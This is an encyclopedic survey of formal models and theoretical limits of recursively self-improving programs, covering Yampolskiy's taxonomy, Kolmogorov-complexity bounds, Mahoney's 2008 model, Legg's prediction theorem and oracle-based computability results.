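# Formal models and theoretical limits of recursively self-improving programs

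## What self-improvement means and how it has been classified

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which a system's improvements also make it better at producing further improvements. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued about it since the 1960s. The questions include whether a program can keep improving itself indefinitely and whether a mathematical proof could settle the matter either way. It makes sense to look for a proof because a program is a finite string of symbols that a machine follows by exact rules, and since the 1930s mathematicians have proved a good deal about what such strings can and cannot do.

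Most people who look for limits on self-improvement have in mind an argument from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that a machine far better than every human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design even better ones. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers later developed this argument in *The Singularity*. The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) came later than the idea. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it in 2001 and 2007 for self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on some task. Most later classifications are based on that distinction.

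### Three classes of self-changing program

In *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted programs that change themselves into three classes: self-modifying, self-improving and recursively self-improving. Yampolskiy treats the classes as separate, although strictly they are nested, since recursive improvement is a kind of improvement and improvement is a kind of modification.

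Self-modification can change a program's code without making it better at anything. A metamorphic computer virus rewrites its own instructions so that detection software no longer recognises them, but its algorithm stays the same.

In self-improvement, a fixed procedure makes the program better at its job. The standard example is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, such as delivery routes, scores each one with a fitness function, and breeds new candidates by mixing and mutating the best. The routes get shorter, but the procedure for scoring and breeding stays as the programmer wrote it. Yampolskiy expects such a program to find the easy improvements first, after which its gains become rarer and smaller.

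Recursive self-improvement (RSI) would replace the original algorithm with a completely different approach, and do so several times, with each version better than the original at optimising its successors. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that did this, though he describes attempts. In a 1987 thesis, Jürgen Schmidhuber applied genetic programming, the breeding of whole programs by mutation and selection, to itself to evolve better methods of genetic programming. Yampolskiy credits Schmidhuber with the first concrete algorithms for RSI, which is slightly inconsistent with saying that no RSI software existed. Presumably he meant software that keeps the process going.

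According to Yampolskiy, a program that engineered a faster type of memory would fit the definition of self-improvement. Extra hardware is not enough by itself, because a program that buys more memory runs better but is no better at improving itself.

In a longer paper, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Yampolskiy describes RSI as getting better at getting better. He adds that a true RSI system should in theory escape diminishing returns, with improvements that grow more substantial over time. This makes escaping diminishing returns part of the definition, but a program might become slightly better at improving itself in every round while its gains still shrink because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

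The 2026 literature has put the line between the second and third classes into symbols. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

X(k+1) = I(k)( X(k) ; Φ(k) )

where X is the thing under change, Φ is the feedback, k counts the versions, and I is the "Improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In a genetic algorithm X changes from round to round and I does not. In RSI the Improver is itself among the things that change. Liu and colleagues draw the practical consequence: a run of better and better agents does not establish that the ability to produce improvements has grown, since a fixed update strategy could have produced all of them.

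*Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between its level 2, where a fixed updater changes the agent, and its level 3, where the updater is itself revised. Whatever revises the updater may be fixed or may revise itself, so a system can be recursive at one level and fixed at the next. Yampolskiy asked in 2015 whether some parts of a program, such as its goals or the module that checks changes, must stay unchanged from one generation to the next.

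Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a less demanding definition in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, where a system performs RSI when it modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the updated version both for later tasks and for further modifications. Their survey includes A-MEM, a method for language agents to organise records of past interactions into notes and revise the links between them. By Yampolskiy's test, A-MEM would belong in the second class unless better notes also made the agent better at keeping notes. The survey also includes Hyperagents, which comes much closer to the third class because one agent does the tasks, another proposes improvements, and both can be modified. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats such cases individually. For example, a coding agent that rewrites its own orchestration code and scores higher on benchmarks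 counts as recursive only if the rewriting affects how it makes later updates.

### Who makes the change, how often, and by what method

Yampolskiy adds several distinctions that are independent of the three classes. In direct RSI, the system makes every modification itself. Indirect RSI involves others, such as several AI systems that work on one another, or a team of programs and human scientists. He is unsure whether the human case qualifies, because the scientists use better tools to build better AI but are not enhanced themselves. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes such cases: it counts any process in which AI facilitates its own research and development, and takes the "self" in a purely structural sense. The choice of definition matters for the limits, because a theorem about an isolated program may not apply to a laboratory that runs experiments and collects data.

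Even in the direct case, if most of the source code changes from generation to generation, it is unclear what "self" has improved. Yampolskiy suggests saying instead that the program tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

Programs also differ in whether they can achieve one, many, or unlimited fundamental improvements. Yampolskiy leaves open whether an upper bound exists, and mentions critics who attribute the lack of any sustained example to a "bootstrap fallacy".

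Self-improvement can also be classified by how the system finds the improved program. Brute search considers every possible string of source code up to some size and selects one that provably brings an improvement. If a better program exists within the size limit, the search is guaranteed to find it, but the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit, and there are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits. Yampolskiy counts Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial, as a variant of this approach. The alternative is engineering, in which the system understands enough to design and test its own replacement. Yampolskiy considers the fundamental open problem of the field to be whether any system can intentionally invent "a more capable and so a more complex system". He assumes here that a more capable system must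 be more complex. The claim that a program cannot output something more complex than itself limits the program's abilities only if that assumption is true.

### Faster, more accurate, or able to do something new

A program can improve in at least three ways, which Yampolskiy distinguishes before discussing limits. It may solve the same problems with less time or memory. It may make fewer errors or come closer to the best possible answer. Or it may become more intelligent in general and handle problems it couldn't before.

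A program can improve by becoming faster, becoming more accurate, or gaining a new ability. Sorting a million names by comparing every name with every other takes on the order of a trillion comparisons, while a cleverer method takes about 20 million. Both return the same list, so only the speed improves. A handwriting recognition program that misreads fewer letters than last year has become more accurate, though its error rate cannot fall below zero. A sorting program that learned to translate Finnish would have gained a new ability.

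The first two kinds are fairly easy to measure because the job stays fixed, but the third is harder. Yampolskiy points out that in general-purpose software a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is an improvement. The theoretical limits also affect the three kinds differently. For example, a proof that some problem is unsolvable doesn't prevent a program from getting faster at solvable ones.

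### What improves, and who validates it

By 2026 researchers were publishing so much on self-improvement that the vocabulary had become a problem. The terms "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" referred to very different goals. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) gathered 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and placed them on two axes, the first of which is what the system improves.

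| What improves | An example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour during use | A model criticises and revises its own draft | 393 |
| The model, through training | A model trains on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer | 340 |
| The evaluator | An agent revises the rubric that scores its reports | 318 |
| The research process | A system searches for new algorithms to train later models | 139 |

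The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these proportions partly reflect the search queries. A single annotator classified the papers and corrected the classifications.

The second axis is who validates the improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, the system validates changes using an automatic signal such as a test suite, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. With no human review, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers fall into the middle category.

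Self-improvement always means improvement according to some evaluator. Chen and colleagues add this consideration to Yampolskiy's scheme and base their main distinction on it. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended RSI changes both the system and the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external standard. The two schemes can classify the same program differently. If a program rewrites its own improver but an outside benchmark decides which rewrites survive, it is recursive by Yampolskiy's test but bounded by Chen and colleagues' standard. Much of the dispute over limits concerns the verifier, the procedure that checks whether a proposed answer or change is good, and where that procedure comes from.

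### Turing machines and the halting problem

To prove anything about all programs, including those not yet written, mathematicians need a definition of a program. The usual one is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a table of rules. Each rule specifies which symbol to write, which way to move, and which state to enter next, given the current state and the symbol being read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* entry gives an example with two states. In the first state, the machine writes 0, moves right and switches to the second. In the second, it writes 1, moves right and switches back. It therefore writes 010101 and continues the pattern endlessly.

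The Turing machine model allows unlimited tape and time. This is unrealistic, but it strengthens the negative results, because an ordinary physical computer cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot compute even with unlimited resources. This inference relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can compute everything that any step-by-step procedure can. The thesis cannot be strictly proved because it equates an informal idea with a formal one, but nobody has found a counterexample.

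Turing also showed how to write any machine's table of rules as a string of symbols, and designed a universal machine that reads such a string from its tape and imitates the machine it describes. Because programs can then be treated as data, one program can read, copy and edit another, or itself, which makes self-rewriting programs possible. But a single universal machine, given the first version of a self-rewriting program and the same inputs, can carry out the program's whole history of rewrites, so rewriting itself never lets a program compute anything that a fixed machine cannot.

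Turing used the universal machine to prove that some problems cannot be solved by any program. The best known today is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. For example, a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes will halt if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A general halting test would therefore settle the conjecture, along with every other question of that form.

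No test can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. One could then build a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. If H answers yes, D loops forever; if H answers no, D halts. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people and programs can still prove that a particular program halts, and they often do.

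### Kolmogorov complexity

Several pessimistic arguments rest on the claim that a program cannot create information, which requires a measure of the information in a single object, such as a program's code. Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) gives the standard example of a program that prints a million zeros, which needs little more than the instruction to repeat and the number one million. By the paper's formula, the number takes at most about 29 bits, and the instruction adds a constant.

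With overwhelming probability, no program that prints the record of a million coin flips is much shorter than the record itself, so K is about a million. This is because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. At most about one string in a million can be compressed by 20 bits or more. The first million binary digits of π look as patternless as the coin flips, but a short program prints them, so their complexity is small.

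The definition depends on the choice of universal machine, or in practice of programming language, but only up to a constant. Suppose the shortest Java program for some string is 5,000 bits long. Combining it with a Java translator written in LISP gives a LISP program with the same output. The shortest LISP program is therefore longer than the shortest Java program by at most the length the translator adds, which is the same for every string. This bound becomes informative only as the strings grow. If the translator takes up several million bits, the bound is almost useless for a string of one million bits.

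K(x) is also uncomputable. One can run all short programs in parallel and keep the shortest that has printed x so far, which gives better and better upper bounds. But a shorter program may still be running, and no general test can determine whether it will halt.

### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

K measures the information in one object. To express how much a system knows about the world, one needs a measure that relates two things. Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one reduces uncertainty about the other:

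I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. If Anna always reports the flip correctly, her report carries one bit of information about it. The report carries about 0.53 bits if she is right nine times out of ten, and none if she guesses blindly.

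The data-processing inequality is the theorem that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about something outside it. In symbols, I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;T(Y)) for any procedure T. Suppose Ben never sees the coin and hears only Anna's report. However long he thinks about it, nothing he produces from it will carry more than 0.53 bits about the coin. If he himself garbles one report in ten, his version will carry only about 0.32 bits. A second witness who independently observes the coin and is as reliable as Anna raises the total to about 0.74 bits.

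Shannon's version concerns averages over random events. Leonid Levin first proved a similar law for individual strings, with a small tolerance. In Grünwald and Vitányi's statement of it, if a program f turns x into f(x), then f(x) can carry at most K(f) bits, plus a constant, more information about y than x did. The tolerance is needed because f may itself contain information about y, and a self-improving program's own code counts as such a source. Random guessing does not get around the law, because the chance of gaining d bits by luck shrinks in proportion to 2^−d. Neither version accounts for the time it takes to use information.

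### Open and closed loops

The inequality applies fully only to a closed loop, a self-improvement process whose data, targets and judgements all come from the system itself. For example, a language model is in a closed loop if it invents questions, answers them, grades the answers itself and trains on those it graded highly. The loop becomes open when it receives an external signal, which is correction from outside the system's current model, such as new data, experiments, proof checkers or game rules.

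Chen and colleagues use "closed loop" more loosely, for any process without human review. They describe A-Evolve-Training, an autonomous system that ran the later training stages of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks with no human in the loop. Partway through, it detected that its internal development score was reaching record highs while external performance stayed flat, and it changed its search in response. It could do this only because it had an external score for comparison, and its objective came from people, so in the strict sense its loop was open. Absolute Zero, a method by which a model sets its own reasoning problems and starts from no human-made tasks, also relies on an external check, because it executes code to verify its answers. It is unclear how much information the code interpreter supplies, since a fairly short program can specify one.

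### The positions

Some pessimists about self-improvement argue that a program with access only to its own code cannot gain information, and others appeal to uncomputable problems or to the physical limits of hardware. Another objection rests on the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that all learning or search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Researchers who train models repeatedly on their own output have reported that the models degrade, and some self-optimising programs stop changing after a few rounds.

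Those who think improvement can continue mostly accept the theorems but dispute how widely they apply. They argue that learning systems receive signals from outside, face a structured world rather than all possible problems, and can gain from computation even without new information. Chen and colleagues take an intermediate position, holding that theory already permits bounded self-refinement, but that open-ended RSI needs either continued contact with data and the environment or some ingredient that current systems lack. Yampolskiy expected the debate to continue until someone finds an insurmountable obstacle or demonstrates a working example.

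## The argument that a program cannot add information to itself

A program that runs without input or randomness cannot print a program with much higher Kolmogorov complexity, K, than its own. Some pessimists use this fact to argue against self-improvement. They reason that a more intelligent program must be more complex, and that no program can print anything more complex than itself, so no program can print a more intelligent one.

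The claim about printing is almost true, and the proof is short. Let p be a program that prints x. Write a new program that contains the shortest description of p's text, followed by an instruction to reconstruct that text and run it. The description takes K(p) bits. The instruction takes some fixed number of bits, c, which is the same for every p. The new program prints x, so the shortest program that prints x cannot be longer than this:

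K(x) ≤ K(p) + c

If p reads an input y, the new program must contain y as well, which adds K(y) to the right-hand side. A program that reads a lot of data can therefore print something far more complex than itself, and the bound restricts only programs that receive no outside data.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complexity and Intelligence*, imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, which is one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth. The organisms compete, and after a set number of generations the program prints the winner. The winner's complexity is at most the program's plus a constant, because running the program produces the winner. This holds even though the organisms might look more intricate with every generation. Complexity would rise sharply if someone made a few million random changes to the simulation, since an exact description would then have to list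 them.

### A machine with a model number

The claim that "a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity" came up in June 2008 on SL4, a mailing list about future technologies such as superhuman AI. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Matt Mahoney (2008), a programmer known for work on data compression, asked whether anyone knew of a model in which agents make themselves more intelligent, and he listed the claim among the reasons for doubting that one exists. He ruled out genetic algorithms, because a fitness function outside the agents' control selects the winners, and agents that receive outside information on how to improve.

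When another member of the list took this as a starting assumption, Peter de Blanc replied that it was false. His counterexample was a machine that prints a copy of itself, except that the model number stored in the copy's memory is one higher. The machine and its descendants form an infinite series in which no two are the same. Suppose the first has a complexity of 5,000 bits. Only finitely many programs are that short, so only finitely many machines have a complexity of 5,000 bits or less. Some machine in the series must therefore be the first to exceed 5,000 bits, and the machine that printed it has a complexity of 5,000 bits or less.

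Thomas McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, accepted the counterexample but thought it missed the point. He cited the general theorem that the complexity of a program's output is at most the complexity of the program plus that of its input, plus a small constant. De Blanc's machine gains complexity through that constant. Its complexity rises slowly because larger model numbers usually take more bits to write down. The rise isn't steady, since some enormous numbers, such as 2 to the power of a million, have very short descriptions.

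McCabe also doubted that the theorem mattered for AI. He pointed out that a billion PCs can do enormously more than one PC without being enormously more complex. If the PCs are identical, a description of all of them needs only a description of one and an instruction to make a billion copies, and the number one billion takes at most about 41 bits.

Mahoney looked for a model in which the parent program alone decides whether its offspring are better, and considered a program that makes a randomly altered copy of itself and plays chess against it, with the loser deleted. After many rounds the survivor should play very well, although improvement would have to stop once the programs had solved chess. The bound on K would not stop improvement sooner, because a program that contains the rules of chess and an instruction to search every line of play to the end is short, and it plays perfectly if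 it has unlimited time.

### Mahoney's model of a self-improving program

In September 2008 Mahoney still knew of no model in which the parent, rather than the environment, sets the goal and measures progress towards it. A few days later he announced a draft with a mathematical definition of RSI, along with a self-improving program that he called "rather trivial". Yampolskiy restates the definition, with some slips in its conditions.

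In this model, a goal is a function G that assigns a score to every natural number. P(t) is the number that program P prints when given t as input and t steps to run, or 0 if it does not finish in time. P has the goal G if, from some point on, the score G(P(t)) never falls as t grows and there is always a later t at which it is higher. For example, Reddy (2020), in *Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a program that looks for large prime numbers within t steps. Its goal could be G(n) = n when n is prime and 0 otherwise.

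A program Q improves on a program P if three conditions hold. Both programs must have the goal G (Yampolskiy's text has "goal Q"), and Q must score higher than P at some time t. Yampolskiy's third condition reads "there is no t at which Q scores higher than P", which contradicts the second. The condition also mentions a later time t', so it presumably means that P does not score higher than Q at any later time t'. With this correction, two programs cannot each improve on the other, as one would want from a definition of improvement.

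An improving sequence is an infinite series of programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, in which each improves on the one before. Mahoney then adds a special input, −1 ("−I" in Yampolskiy's text), to which a program responds by printing another program. P₁ is an RSI program if, on this input, P₁ prints P₂, P₂ prints P₃, and so on, and these programs form an improving sequence.

Nothing new enters such a sequence, because the special input is always the same. How complex can the nth program be? Applying the bound K(x) ≤ K(p) + c to each step separately would allow c extra bits per version, or a million times c by the millionth. But there is a much shorter way to describe the millionth program. Write down P₁, the number n, and an instruction to produce the successor n − 1 times over. This gives

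K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c

where c is now the length of the loop. A standard code writes n in at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits. The first term covers the digits of n, and the rest is overhead that marks where the number ends. Computer scientists summarise the result as K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + O(log n), which means that the growth is at most proportional to the logarithm of n. For the millionth version the digits take about 20 bits and the overhead about 10. Together with the fixed cost of the loop, that is all the complexity the program can have gained in a million rewrites, and 30 bits is less than four letters of ordinary text take up. The billionth version can have gained only about 11 bits more.

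### Better scores from almost no information

Yampolskiy infers from this result that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice. A simple example shows that such a program could still get much better at a task.

Let Pᵢ be a program that returns i × t on input t, except that on input −1 it prints its own text with i raised by one. Let the score be the number returned, so larger is better. This is de Blanc's machine with the model number used as a multiplier. It meets all of Mahoney's conditions. Each program's score rises with t, and each successor scores higher than its parent once t is large enough for both to finish the multiplication. When t is a million, P₁ scores a million and the millionth version scores a trillion. Later versions outscore P₁ by any chosen factor, while their complexity grows only with the logarithm of i.

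The gap is even wider if the ith version multiplies by 2 to the power of i instead of by i. The millionth version then multiplies by a number with about 300,000 digits, given enough steps to write out the answer. The number of extra bits is the same as before, apart from the constant.

The same programs, with the same complexities, have a ceiling on their performance if the score is changed to 1 − 1/n, where n is the number printed. The scores still rise from version to version forever, so this is still an improving sequence, but no score reaches 1. Mahoney's theorem therefore limits the information in a program but not its performance, which depends on what is being scored.

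Printing large numbers is a silly goal. Mahoney himself had objected to a proposed measure of intelligence because a program that printed "paperclip" forever would score well on it. The example also lacks what Yampolskiy and others mean by recursion, since every version finds its successor the same way, by adding one. The definition doesn't require the programs to get better at improving themselves.

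A list member who signed as Denis raised a more basic objection to the draft. Denis argued that "rewriting itself" is an illusion because there is no real difference between a program and its data. A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle keeps a changing list of moves still to make. One could regard that list as a program that rewrites itself, but nothing interesting has happened. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes an exchange in which Mahoney agreed. He wrote that, under the draft's definitions, RSI was no different from a simple goal-directed program whose output would improve with more time.

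Mahoney then tried to explain in words what the definition should have captured. Books on how to write books might count as RSI, as might computer-aided design of faster computers, but machine learning, human education and evolution would not, because RSI should use no external information that was unavailable at the start. This makes RSI a closed loop by definition, so any bound on closed loops applies to it. Such a bound does not carry over to a system that reads new data while it improves, even if the system also rewrites its own learning method.

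### Why a predictor of everything must be complex

The argument needs a premise that connects limited complexity to limited ability, and the best candidate is a theorem about prediction. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next symbol. The predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, and it counts as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however many it makes first. The sequences are limited to those that some program can generate.

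Even so, every predictor fails on some sequence. In one such sequence, each bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts from the earlier bits, so the predictor is always wrong. A program can generate this sequence using only the predictor's text and a short instruction to flip its predictions, so the sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c, where p is the predictor.

Now suppose that p can learn every sequence with a complexity of n or less. It cannot learn the contrary sequence, so the complexity of that sequence must be greater than n. But it is also at most K(p) + c. Therefore

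K(p) > n − c

A predictor that can learn every sequence of up to a million bits must contain roughly a million bits. Legg shows that random guessing does not avoid this requirement, because the program generating the sequence can compute which symbol the predictor is less likely to output and write that one, leaving the predictor no more accurate than a coin toss. The theorem also has versions for complexity measures that account for running time or memory, because flipping one symbol takes little extra time or memory.

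Combined with the bound on Pₙ, Legg's theorem gives the argument its strongest form. If the nth version of a closed self-improving program can learn every sequence of complexity up to m, then

m ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + a constant

For example, a program that starts with a complexity of one million bits cannot learn every sequence of up to two million bits in any realistic number of rewrites. However cleverly it rewrites itself, it would need on the order of 2^1,000,000 versions.

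That limits how general a closed program can become, but it does not imply that such a program cannot improve. Legg's theorem is about learning every sequence up to a certain complexity, including one constructed to defeat the predictor in question. A simple predictor can still learn particular sequences that are far more complex than itself. For example, a sequence of a million coin flips followed by endless zeros has a complexity of about a million bits, but a tiny program that always predicts 0 learns it after about half a million mistakes. A slightly longer program can learn any sequence that endlessly repeats the same block, however long and patternless the block is.

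The theorem also gives only a minimum. A predictor needs about n bits to learn everything up to complexity n, but most programs of that size cannot do so. Legg's nearly minimal predictor illustrates this. For n = 1,000 it takes about 1,021 bits plus a constant, and nearly all of those bits encode h, the number of programs of up to 1,000 bits that generate an infinite sequence. The predictor runs all programs up to that length in parallel until h of them have produced enough symbols, then follows one that agrees with the sequence so far. Eventually only the programs that generate infinite sequences can keep up, and the predictions become correct.

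Replacing h with a random number of the same length leaves the complexity about the same but almost certainly ruins the predictor. If the number is too high, the predictor waits forever for programs that never produce another symbol, and if it is too low, the predictor may act before the right program has produced its next one. The predictor needs the correct 1,000 bits, and K doesn't distinguish them from 1,000 random bits.

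A genetic algorithm that takes its mutations from a physical noise source is not subject to the bound, because every random bit it keeps can add to its complexity. If it takes them from a pseudo-random number generator, the bound applies in full, because the generator is an ordinary program started from a short seed. But few programmers would expect the algorithm to find noticeably better delivery routes with physical noise than with the generator.

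### Better predictors can be simpler

The Twitter user atroyn has made the argument from a stronger premise than anything Legg proved. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, quotes most of it. In the argument, atroyn defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the state of the world from the available information. Atroyn then claims that a more intelligent program must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity than a less intelligent one, and concludes that the less intelligent program cannot produce the more intelligent one.

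The LessWrong reply accepts that the successor is no more complex than the original program, as long as the original writes it before observing anything of the world. It rejects the idea that better predictors must be more complex. A fairly short program can specify an ideal reasoner that starts from fixed prior probabilities and updates them correctly after each observation. A flawed reasoner gets many cases wrong in different ways, and a complete description of it has to include those mistakes. Flawed reasoners can therefore be almost arbitrarily complex, even though they all reason worse than the simple one.

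For example, suppose a program multiplies three-digit numbers by looking up the answer in a stored table of all 810,000 products, and 1,000 randomly scattered entries are wrong. Recording the locations of the errors alone takes about 11,000 bits. The program might detect that nearly all the entries fit the ordinary rule for multiplication and replace the table with the rule. The new version makes no mistakes and is simpler by more than 10,000 bits. The program needed no outside information to make this improvement, and the bound on K does not restrict it because the bound limits only increases in K.

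The premise of atroyn's argument is nearly true if the first program is the shortest possible one that predicts as well as it does. A better predictor also reaches that standard, so it cannot be shorter, though it could be the same length or longer by the few bits that the theorem allows. But there is no reason to think that a program written by people, or by an earlier version of itself, would be the shortest possible at its level; the multiplication table, for example, was much longer than it needed to be.

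Yudkowsky had raised the same objection in 2008, against an argument about the halting problem. By reasoning similar to Legg's, a program that correctly decides halting for every program up to some size cannot be much smaller than that size. Some people conclude that a program must take in information and become more complex to decide more cases. Yudkowsky calls this a non sequitur, since taking in random bits also raises complexity but doesn't help with mathematics.

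Yudkowsky overstated the point in one respect when he wrote that he would be astonished if any Turing machine with 500 states could solve the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states. Readers of the essay pointed out that such a machine exists. It only has to contain whichever 50-state machine runs longest before halting. It runs that machine and counts the steps, and any other machine of that size still running after that many steps will never halt. But nobody has a reliable way to identify the longest-running machine. Like Legg's number h, its description is a short piece of information that would be extremely useful to anyone who could recognise it.

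### What an isolated program can and cannot find out

Yudkowsky's main example shows that low complexity is compatible with very great ability. A program of about 400 bits simulates an entire universe, where life evolves and a civilisation eventually spreads across the galaxies and does mathematics for an unimaginably long time. By the definition of K, this civilisation and everything it has learned contain about 400 bits. A single human brain is far more complex, because it takes many more bits to pick out one particular brain from all the possible ones, but it would be odd to call the brain the better mathematician. The example is no guide to building such a system, because it relies on unlimited memory and time, and nobody knows which 400 bits to write.

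A related argument, which Yampolskiy presents as a possible proof by contradiction, does not involve complexity. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, then rewrites itself so that it can. The rewriting could count as part of solving the problem, in which case the program could solve it all along, contrary to the assumption. Yudkowsky compares this reasoning to the idea that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. The contradiction appears only if "can solve" includes whatever the program might later become. In the everyday sense, what a program can do now may differ greatly from what it can do later. AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, was far stronger after training than before, although its complexity had barely changed.

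The information argument does hold for facts that a program could only learn by observation. A program that contains the rules of chess can in principle work out the best move in any position, since the rules determine the answer. But it cannot work out who won the world championship in 1972, and neither can any later version it leads to, however intelligent.

A program cannot get the missing fact by simulation. It could simulate every possible history of the chess world, including the real one, but some of those histories would have the other player winning, and it would need the missing fact to pick out the real one. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the Earth. The laws of physics might fit into 500 bits or so, and running them might produce the whole universe, but to print only the Earth, a program would also have to specify where the Earth is. In a big enough universe, that takes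 about as much information as listing the positions of all the Earth's atoms.

In Yudkowsky's view, a program can learn mathematics without outside input. With unlimited memory, a closed program could write out every sensory experience it might have within some number of steps, together with its own reaction to each, and its complexity would not increase. If one of those experiences would have led it to a proof, it could find the proof without having the experience. A program can learn where in the universe it is by observing the stars, but it will hardly learn any mathematics from them that it couldn't have learned from a large enough simulation.

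Most practical knowledge is like the result of a chess championship, which a program can't work out from the rules of chess. In 2008 Mahoney estimated that the genetic information for a human brain is about 10 million bits, and that the brain can learn about a billion. If those billion bits have no shorter description, then by the bound on K at least 99 per cent of them must come from outside the genome. McCabe thought the issue was moot for real machines, because the input to any real-world device is hugely complex.

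## Ceilings set by uncomputable problems, hard problems and physics

A program that reads outside data can escape the bound on K, but other limits would still apply. It could not solve the halting problem, however much data it stored. Some solvable problems may take longer than the age of the universe to solve, and every computer has a limited supply of matter and energy. On one view, these limits are fixed and self-improvement has to stop when it reaches them. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, gives the example of checkers, which researchers have solved, so a program that uses the solution cannot play any better.

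### Self-revision with and without outside help

Rewriting never lets a program compute anything that a fixed universal machine cannot. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, extends this result to agents that can also ask for help. Lu represents the help as an oracle, an idealised source of answers that a program can consult but need not be able to compute. An oracle A could stand for a database, for example, or for a teacher who is always right. The theory then considers the class

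C(A) = { D : D ≤ᴛ A }

where D is a task made up of yes-or-no questions, and D ≤ᴛ A means that some program with access to A answers every question in D correctly and always stops. The program may take as long as it likes. If A gives only answers that a computer could work out for itself, C(A) is simply the class of computable tasks.

Suppose an agent rewrites its solver, its memory, its tests and the mechanism that proposes further rewrites, any number of times. If a program with access to A can carry out each step, then one fixed program with access to A can carry out all of them. It stores the agent's current code as data, makes each change in turn, and continues until the agent gives its answer. Anything the agent can decide after its revisions was therefore in C(A) from the start. The halting problem for programs that can consult A is always outside C(A). Turing's proof still works because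 the contrary program D can consult A too.

Only a stronger oracle enlarges the class of tasks an agent can solve. An agent that forwards questions to a new oracle E can answer everything E can, however simple the agent's own code is. Lu gives three conditions under which moving from resource A to a new resource B strictly enlarges C(A), the class of tasks solvable with A: some task lies outside C(A), B makes that task solvable, and B provides everything A did. A finite set of training answers cannot meet these conditions, because a program could have contained the same answers as a list.

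C(A) includes everything that any program could do with A's help, but a particular agent may do very little of it. In one of Lu's examples, an agent keeps a table of the answers it has worked out. The set of questions it can quickly answer grows forever, while C(A) stays the same.

An agent that may change its answers indefinitely can go beyond C(A) in a weaker sense. For example, it could answer "no" at once when asked whether a program halts, then switch to "yes" if it sees the program stop. It changes each answer at most once and is eventually right about every program, but a "no" might still change. If some procedure could always pick a time when the current answer was right, the task would already be in C(A).

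### Learning from a teacher and then doing without one

Lu also asks when an agent has learned enough to dismiss its teacher. In a small case, the inputs are strings of three bits and the hidden rule is

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ (mod 2)

where each θ is 0 or 1. The rule checks whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd, and there are eight possible rules. Say the hidden one is x₁ + x₃. The agent asks about 100, and the teacher answers 1, so θ₁ is 1. The answer for 110 is also 1, so θ₂ must be 0. A question about 010 would be wasted, because the first two answers already imply that the answer is 0. The rules x₁ and x₁ + x₃ both still fit, and they disagree on the four inputs that end in 1. The agent therefore asks about 001, gets the answer 1, and can now answer all eight inputs alone.

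The agent needs at least three yes-or-no questions to guarantee that it finds the right rule, because two answers can distinguish at most four of the eight rules. It may rewrite the part of itself that chooses the questions, but it still needs three informative answers. Learning the rule gives the agent a new ability but doesn't enlarge the class of functions it can compute, because the rule was computable from the beginning.

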